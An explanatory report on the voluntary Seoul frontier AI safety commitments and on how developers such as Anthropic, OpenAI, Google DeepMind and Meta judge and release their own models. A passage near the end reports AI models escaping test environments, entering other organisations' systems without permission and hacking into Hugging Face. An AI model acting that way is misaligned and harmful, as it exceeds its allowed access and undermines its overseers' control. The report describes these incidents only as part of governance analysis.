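# Frontier AI developers certifying their own models under international voluntary commitments

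## What companies promised at Seoul, and who was left to judge it

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short. The companies promised to settle in advance how much risk from their models would be too much, to test the models against that limit, and to hold back any model that they could not keep within it. The promises are voluntary. Each company chooses its own limits, runs the tests and announces the result, so the arrangement amounts to self-certification: a developer's own declaration that its model meets limits which the developer set. (No company issues an actual certificate. The word is only a name for the practice.)

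A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced ones, or more so. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The commitments mainly address the severe risks of such models but don't define "severe". Ministers at the same summit issued a statement that was a little more concrete. In a note on that statement, the law firm Freshfields gives the examples of AI that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight.

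Companies made their promises at Seoul, the second in a series of summits, while governments were still keen on AI safety. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a joint declaration on frontier AI. Several governments went on to found AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a further declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and the United States and the UK declined to sign its closing statement. Within days, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body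 that tests AI models. The theme at New Delhi in February 2026 was "impact", meaning the spread and use of AI, especially in developing countries. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In the preamble, each signatory promises to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework that explains how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models. The signatories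 also affirm good practices such as red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour. Their approaches "may evolve" because the science is still developing, provided that they tell the public and give reasons.

Under paragraph I, a company assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where the company thinks fit, before and during training. It should look at what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that reduce risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it, or protecting its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The assessments draw on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A company should consider outside evaluations as well as its own, including any by its home government, that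 of the country where it is headquartered.

Under Paragraph II, the core of the scheme, each company sets its own thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it must add safeguards or stop. A hypothetical threshold is that a model can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The company should explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and stay in line with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. The definitions at the end of the text allow thresholds to be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting of use "and/or other relevant risk factors". This is broad enough to allow a marginal-risk clause, which judges a model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The definitions also require that "it should be possible to assess"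 whether a model has breached a threshold, but they do not specify who should be able to do so.

Under paragraph III, the company describes the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. Under paragraph IV, it sets out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It will continue developing or deploying the model only if it assesses that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", where no safeguards can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

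In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments, and in paragraph VI they promise to adhere to them, with internal rules, assigned roles and enough resources. Paragraph VII covers what they publish. Paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders and touches on a distinction that much of the later argument depends on. In a compliance review, outsiders check whether a company followed its own safety framework; in an adequacy review, they check whether the framework is good enough. Signatories promise to explain whether and how outsiders are involved in such reviews, but they do not promise to undergo either kind.

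| Paragraph | What the company promises | Who decides whether it has kept the promise | Words that leave room |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before release | The company | "as appropriate" (twice); "should consider" |
| II | To set thresholds and watch whether a model crosses them | The company; readers can see that thresholds exist | "unless adequately mitigated"; "as appropriate" |
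| III | To describe the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds | The company; readers can see that a description exists | "such as", before the examples of safeguards |
| IV | To go ahead only if residual risk stays below the thresholds, and otherwise to stop | The company | "only if they assess"; "in the extreme" |
| V | To keep improving its methods | The company | "take into account", of best practice and standards; no sum or target |
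| VI | To adhere to paragraphs I–V | The company, through its internal governance | "sufficient resources" |
| VII | To be open about how it carries out paragraphs I–VI | The company, which also weighs what to withhold | "except insofar as"; "as appropriate" |
| VIII | To explain the part outsiders play | Any reader can see that an explanation exists | "how, if at all" |

Some of the soft wording is prudent. The exception in paragraph VII lets companies withhold details that would help people get around their safeguards. It also lets them withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, and each company makes that judgment itself. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* highlighted this limit in its coverage of the day's news. The commitments still call for companies to share a fuller version with "trusted actors" such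 as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

That phrase occurs four times in the eight paragraphs. One instance concerns assessment before and during training. The other three concern steps where an outsider might be involved: the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds, and the sharing of information too sensitive to publish.

The words "if they assess" in paragraph IV probably matter most. Because of them, a company that releases a model after honestly concluding that its residual risk is below the threshold has kept its promise, even if the conclusion is wrong. The sentence about stopping altogether has no such qualifier, and on its face it sets an objective test of whether safeguards can keep the risk down. But the company is the only party in the text that could make that finding.

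### Four jobs and one company to do them

Certification involves setting a limit, testing the product against it, deciding whether the product may be released, and publicly declaring that it complies. Different people can do these four jobs, and the party being certified may do none of them, as when a learner driver takes a driving test.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer sets the limit (paragraph II), does the testing (paragraphs I and II), decides on release (paragraph IV), and reports on its own adherence (paragraphs VI and VII). Outsiders can offer "input". The UK government's official announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, uses the same term, saying companies would take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments, "as appropriate". This input is only advice, and the text gives home governments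 no veto and no right to test a model before release. It also provides for no verifier and no penalty.

Besides the four jobs, developers have two smaller powers. In practice, they decide which of their models the commitments cover. The commitments apply only to frontier models, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and the text doesn't specify who decides whether a model is close enough to count. Developers may also change a threshold they find inconvenient, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

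Suppose a developer's new model scores above its threshold for help with biological weapons. The developer may add safeguards, test again and conclude that the remaining risk is below the threshold. It may decide that scientific understanding has changed and publicly revise the threshold. Or it may shelve the model. All three choices are consistent with the commitments, and an outside scientist who disagrees with the developer's choice can publish a criticism but has no body to appeal to.

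Public scrutiny was supposed to help hold companies to their promises. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, said in the UK government's announcement that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough". Thresholds do help with this, because nobody can accuse a company of crossing one it hasn't written down. But the public also needs to know enough about a model to judge, and most of that information starts out with the company.

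Critics object to the Seoul arrangement because it leaves developers to judge their own models, and an old legal maxim holds that nobody should be a judge in their own case. When a developer's money and reputation depend on a release, even an honest developer's judgement can be biased without it noticing, and everyone else has a reason to distrust its verdict even if the verdict is correct.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister and one of the Seoul hosts, had made the same objection seven months earlier, shortly before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of and had incentives to build the best models fastest, so "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". At the close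 of the Bletchley summit, he announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, and he spoke of external validation, as City A.M.'s *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported.

Little of this reached the Seoul text. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to the UK's institute before deployment. According to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly, three of them had still not done so by late April 2024. A month later, paragraph I of the Seoul text said only that companies "should consider" external evaluations. In comments the Science Media Centre published on Sunak's speech, one expert had already said that he rejected self-marking yet seemed "content to continue to allow this to happen anyway".

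In fairness to Sunak, he had promised government testing but no law to back it up. In the same speech he announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, which was to examine and test new models, and argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. But he did not want to "rush to regulate", and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". On that view the Seoul commitments were a step towards something firmer, and several of their supporters said so. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed them in the official announcement and added that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought they laid a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

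### Who signed

Nine of the original sixteen companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Zhipu.ai, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Cohere and Mistral AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty.

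Eleven of the twenty companies are American. Three are Chinese (Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai), two Korean (Naver and Samsung), two Emirati (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and one Canadian (Cohere). France's Mistral AI is the only one from the European Union. This spread was a selling point in 2024, because American and Chinese developers rarely signed up to the same text. But it also means that "home government" refers to six different governments, and the US government's input on a threshold may differ from the Chinese government's. Governments did say in a ministerial statement that they aimed to develop shared thresholds, but China did not join the statement.

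Several large developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, did not sign the commitments at Seoul, though they did sign a Chinese pledge. The commitments are separate from the Seoul AI Business Pledge of the following day ("The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge*, 2024). More Korean firms signed the Business Pledge, including Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. It is a broader statement about responsible AI, innovation and shared benefits, with no thresholds and no promise to stop.

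### Who checks the neighbouring pledges

AI companies made promises as a group both before and after Seoul. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more followed two months later: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. McKay reported in *Eight More AI Companies Commit to Voluntary National AI Safety Efforts* that the White House called the pledges "an important bridge". The White House appointed no body to verify them.

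The G7's scheme does have an administrator, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which developers report what they do about each action. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, all Seoul signatories, backed the questionnaire from the start.

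Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", so a complete but inaccurate report could pass. A company that completes the exercise nevertheless appears, with its logo, on a public list under the Hiroshima process's brand. The reports are still of some use. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), at the Brookings Institution, found that companies got value from the documentation process both internally and externally, and that the loose format let many kinds of organisation take part.

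Seventeen companies in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the commitments closely follow the Seoul text, with similar language on red-teaming and on openness about what models can and cannot do. The companies promise to assess safety before release and to keep testing afterwards. Five more firms signed an updated version in July 2025, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also mentions reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot examine its conclusions or the evidence for them.

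China differs from the other cases because its law requires an outside check on some models before release. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI model that could sway opinion has had to register it with regulators and pass a security assessment first. The Seoul commitments alone require no outside check. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and focus much less on catastrophes.

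In February 2026, thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including seven that had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. The second undertaking leaves "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither undertaking covers thresholds for severe risk or holding a model back.

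Observers disagreed about whether that mattered. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped for binding agreements later. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had made it into the official outcome. The companies are to report their progress through existing channels. *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the Hiroshima framework as an example. Under that framework, the OECD's staff will check that the links work.

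## How a developer certifies its own model, step by step

The Seoul signatories left each company to write its own procedure for judging its models. Four of the resulting safety frameworks cover most of the best-known models from outside China. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached its second version the same month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but in May OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

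Staff at the companies do the same jobs in roughly the same order, though the companies use different terms for nearly everything. Staff identify the risks, set thresholds, test the model, choose safeguards, judge the remaining risk, decide whether to release the model and publish a report.

### Naming the risks and setting the thresholds

A developer starts with threat modelling, tracing the steps by which a model could lead to a disaster. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to make one of those paths possible. Meta holds workshops with its own experts and sometimes outside ones, and keeps only outcomes that are plausible enough to simulate, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Harm that builds up slowly can therefore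 fall outside the framework, though Meta commits to dealing with it through other processes.

The lists overlap but are not identical. All four companies include chemical and biological weapons and, in some form, AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's current table has none. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, which it marks as exploratory.

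Company insiders approve these lists. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, according to the framework text that METR reproduces. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint part of its board. Each company publishes its framework, so outsiders can at least read the thresholds.

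Most weapons thresholds concern uplift, the extra help a model gives compared with what a person could manage without it. For biology, every company has a threshold for people who are not experts:

- OpenAI's "High" level, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic's lower threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
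- Google DeepMind's is uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".
- Meta's "High" level applies if releasing a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario such as small, low-skilled cells mastering complex laboratory work.

OpenAI's wording comes closest to describing an experiment. One could recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half the tools available in 2021, assign both groups a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, and compare the results, though someone would still have to decide how large a gap counts as "meaningful". Anthropic's wording would support much the same experiment. Google DeepMind's is harder to test because expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by the harm it would cause, and the chance depends partly on how many people are trying, which no test of a model can reveal.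 Meta's wording depends heavily on how one reads "substantially".

xAI and Magic, two other signatories, rely much more on numerical benchmarks, as METR notes. Anyone with the right access can check whether a model beat a score. But a score on a written exam may be a poor guide to what a would-be poisoner could do with the model.

Developers set their most precise numerical thresholds for things they can observe in their own business. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of that automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 81-fold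 (9 × 9). Anthropic still revised its wording in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These definitions use different baselines. OpenAI compares with 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher biology threshold, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Meta counts an outcome only if people could not bring it about today without general-purpose AI. So a competitor's release of a dangerous model does not change these baselines. Staff consider competitors mainly when judging the residual risk.

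### Testing the model and choosing safeguards

Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It reassesses later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the earlier case for release. Staff run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold below the actual danger threshold, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. They also try to test the model with the tools and computing power that users are likely to add.

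When a model trips the alarm, staff estimate how close it is to the real threshold and draw up a response plan, which usually adds safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the threshold and its risks are acceptable, they may set the alarm higher instead. This is sensible when the alarm was set too low, but a hurried company could also do it to avoid adding safeguards.

At Meta, evaluators typically test a version of the model without its safety measures and compare it with similar models from Meta and other companies. They don't use a fixed set of tests. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model to one of three levels: moderate or lower, high, or critical. The level determines which security measures Meta must have in place before it can consider release.

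Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. The company dropped the figure in 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support one. Its current policy promises an argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will decide the question. Outsiders can therefore read the threshold long before a release, but they can't know what result would count as crossing it.

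For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, METR lists several kinds of evidence on biology: trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scores on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A company has to weigh such results together because none directly measures the ability to build a weapon.

Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. It also pays outsiders who find ways round the defences. Other safeguards protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could strip out the safety training.

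Companies accept some security risk in exchange for speed. For models that pose biological risks, Google DeepMind recommends security designed to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not the strongest states. It reasons that the amateurs who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. For models at its critical level, Meta promises to prevent theft and tampering as far as technically feasible "and commercially practicable".

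### Judging what is left, and deciding on release

Next, staff assess how much risk remains. At Google DeepMind they may consider how well the safeguards work, how likely people are to bypass them, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what rival models already offer. If a model has reached one of the main thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

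Every company's standard for passing is qualitative. Google DeepMind requires risk to be at "an acceptable level", OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and Meta requires it to be reduced to that of a model it would have rated moderate or lower. None of these standards specifies a probability or a number of deaths, so whoever applies them has a good deal of discretion in deciding whether a model passes.

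| Company | Who prepares the judgement | Who decides | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts, with feedback from colleagues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which normally hear afterwards |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board, which can reverse the decision |
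| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the risk assessment and safety case | "The appropriate governance function" | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The Chief AI Officer, whose approval the director needs; the board oversees compliance |

At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety reviewers, and the board can overrule the chief executive. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer can overrule the director who runs the risk assessment. Google DeepMind doesn't identify who makes up its "governance function", so readers can't tell whether those people are also responsible for the product's success. Its section on governance is one paragraph long. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called that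 section "thin".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than an adviser because the job includes approving releases. But the same officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can make these reports anonymously, and if one concerns the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

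No government, auditor or outside scientist can veto a release under any of the four frameworks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report. The company also commits to a compliance review of its main procedures about once a year.

### What the public gets to read

When companies release a major model, they publish a long technical document, often called a system card, on its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. Meta promises a "preparedness report" that includes test results, the reasons for the decision and any known problems that could make the tests misleading.

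The closest thing to a certificate is the verdict in the developer's own safety report. Meta assessed its Muse Spark model under a framework it had written itself, and concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the model presented "acceptable levels of residual risks under our Advanced AI Scaling Framework".

Anthropic also publishes a wider risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. In it, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It may redact trade secrets or dangerous details but must disclose that it has redacted them, and at least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions.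 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the report's misalignment assessment.

Google DeepMind's disclosure promises are mainly about informing governments. If the company itself judges that a model has reached a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities.

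### Anthropic's two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how much can depend on one judgement. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of "world-leading specialists", who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and an attack at least as bad as COVID-19.

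CB-1 has become the easier decision. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached CB-1. It had done the same for Claude Opus 5 in July, and did so for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released with the biological protections it had used for Opus 5. Treating a model this way lets Anthropic apply the safeguards without proving that the model could help a novice build a weapon. If Anthropic is wrong, the model needlessly refuses some requests from honest biologists.

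Wrongly concluding that a model falls short of CB-2 could have far worse consequences, and Anthropic has been less sure of its judgments about this threshold. In June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

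InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unofficial summary of the June system card, lists the evidence behind these verdicts: automated benchmarks, uplift trials, attacks by outside red teams and the opinions of external experts. None of it can settle the CB-2 question directly. Evaluators won't have a team build a novel weapon to see whether the model can replace the specialist, so they have to infer the answer from safer tasks.

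According to the same summary, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination after colleagues give feedback, which is consistent with the officer's power under the policy to approve releases. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before its release, but did not test it for biology. METR was not paid for the work. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), agrees with the biology verdict but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

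Anthropic had changed the threshold shortly before the June judgement. Until 26 May, CB-2 concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies. To meet the new version, a model must be able to stand in for a leading specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and there is a fair case for it, because almost any good scientific tool helps experts somewhat. Still, a model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers looks closer to the old wording than to the new one. Anthropic needed board approval for the new wording, but it can judge that a model falls short of the threshold without a board vote.

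A finding that a model crosses the CB-2 threshold would not by itself stop its release. Anthropic promises that it would then extend its existing type of protection to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations for detecting the threat. It recommends much stronger security against theft for the whole industry, but does not commit to providing it alone.

Anthropic manages much of the remaining risk by controlling who gets which version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos.

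### When a competitor's model changes the answer

A company following these steps may conclude that its model is dangerous but that withholding it would achieve little, because people could use a rival's model instead. Marginal-risk clauses allow this argument.

Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind similarly argues that certain safeguards protect society only if all relevant companies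 adopt them.

The clauses differ in how much a company must do to use them. At Google DeepMind, a rival model with equal abilities and weaker safeguards is one factor that can make a release look less risky. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

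Anthropic also requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The company must describe how its models compare with competitors' and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. If it has a clear lead with a model past its threshold for automated AI research, it promises to delay unless it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has such a lead.

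Meta once built a similar idea into the threshold itself. Under its earlier framework, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a strict reading, only the first model with a dangerous ability could cross it, because anyone refused by a second model could turn to the first. In April 2026, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a replacement that Meta called "more rigorous". The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute", which a second or third model can do as well as the first. "Uniquely enable" remains only in part of the definition of the critical level.

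The argument for marginal risk is strongest when models are substitutes for each other. If an attacker already has a capable model with no safeguards, an equally capable model with better safeguards may add almost no risk. The argument is weaker when each new model gives attackers another chance, for instance because a trick that fails against one company's safeguards works against another's. It is also weaker when several companies make the same argument in turn.

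Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000. Ten companies release models in turn, and each finds that its own model would raise the current risk by 10%. Each calls the increase small and goes ahead, as its own rule allows. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of 1.1 to the tenth power, to about 2.6 in 1,000.

If the companies had instead agreed at the outset to limit the total increase in risk to 50%, the first four releases would have stayed within the limit, at 1.46 times the starting level, and the fifth would have exceeded it, at 1.61 times. But someone would have to estimate the combined risk from all ten models and tell the fifth company to stop, and the Seoul commitments don't assign anyone to do this.

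## The case for leaving the judgement with developers

Many people in the AI industry and the Trump administration think the company that built a model should keep deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Nobody knows in advance whether a new frontier model is safe, and the people who trained it may be best placed to find out. Sunak's phrase about homework understates the case for this view, because a teacher marking homework already knows the answers.

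### Why the developer

After meeting AI executives in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The argument has some merit, because a developer's staff have the unreleased versions of the model, the training records and months of experience with how it behaves. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before launch has to learn most of that from them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on a similar idea in 2023, when they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which developers pool their expertise on testing and safety.

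However, judging whether a model would help a terrorist requires knowledge of terrorists as well as of the model. OpenAI concedes this in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which says the US government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Much of the developer's advantage is also access to the model, which it could choose to share, although its staff's know-how is harder to hand over.

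Defenders also argue that the technology changes faster than rules can. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier report by a House task force. Anthropic's two rewordings of its threshold for automated AI research support this argument, because a law containing the April 2026 wording would have been out of date by July.

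Reviews also take time. A White House draft order in May 2026 gave the government 90 days to review new frontier models. Industry figures objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, and the order Trump signed allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Anthropic gave its verdicts on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in June, September and November. A 90-day wait would have lasted roughly as long as the interval between one model and the next.

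This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against a law that names a judge and lets the judge choose the tests, since the judge could change them without new legislation. Johnson also blamed "elusive" consensus, but that is a problem with Congress and has no bearing on who would judge a model well.

Secrecy is another argument for leaving the judgement with developers. Every extra organisation with a copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. Test results can also be dangerous, because a tester who shows exactly how a model could help someone make a pathogen has written part of the instructions for making one. However, outside testers don't need a copy of the weights. They can question the model on the developer's computers, under the developer's security, which removes most of the risk of theft but leaves the problem of dangerous findings.

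Developers' failures to contain their own tests weaken this argument. Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

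Defenders add that a voluntary promise has consequences once a company publishes it, because customers, investors and courts can then hold it against the company. Companies do worry about courts. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, and OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But that suit alleges that the break-in violated a California law on computer fraud, a claim the plaintiffs could have made even if OpenAI had never published a safety framework. The case shows that people can sue over harm after it happens, but it offers little evidence that courts will enforce a promise about thresholds.

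The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by American companies, could perhaps do more. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the commission's chairman helps to lead the task force. Yet Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the commission. Legal exposure also has a drawback, because if a precise promise is easier to sue over, a company's lawyers will prefer a vague one.

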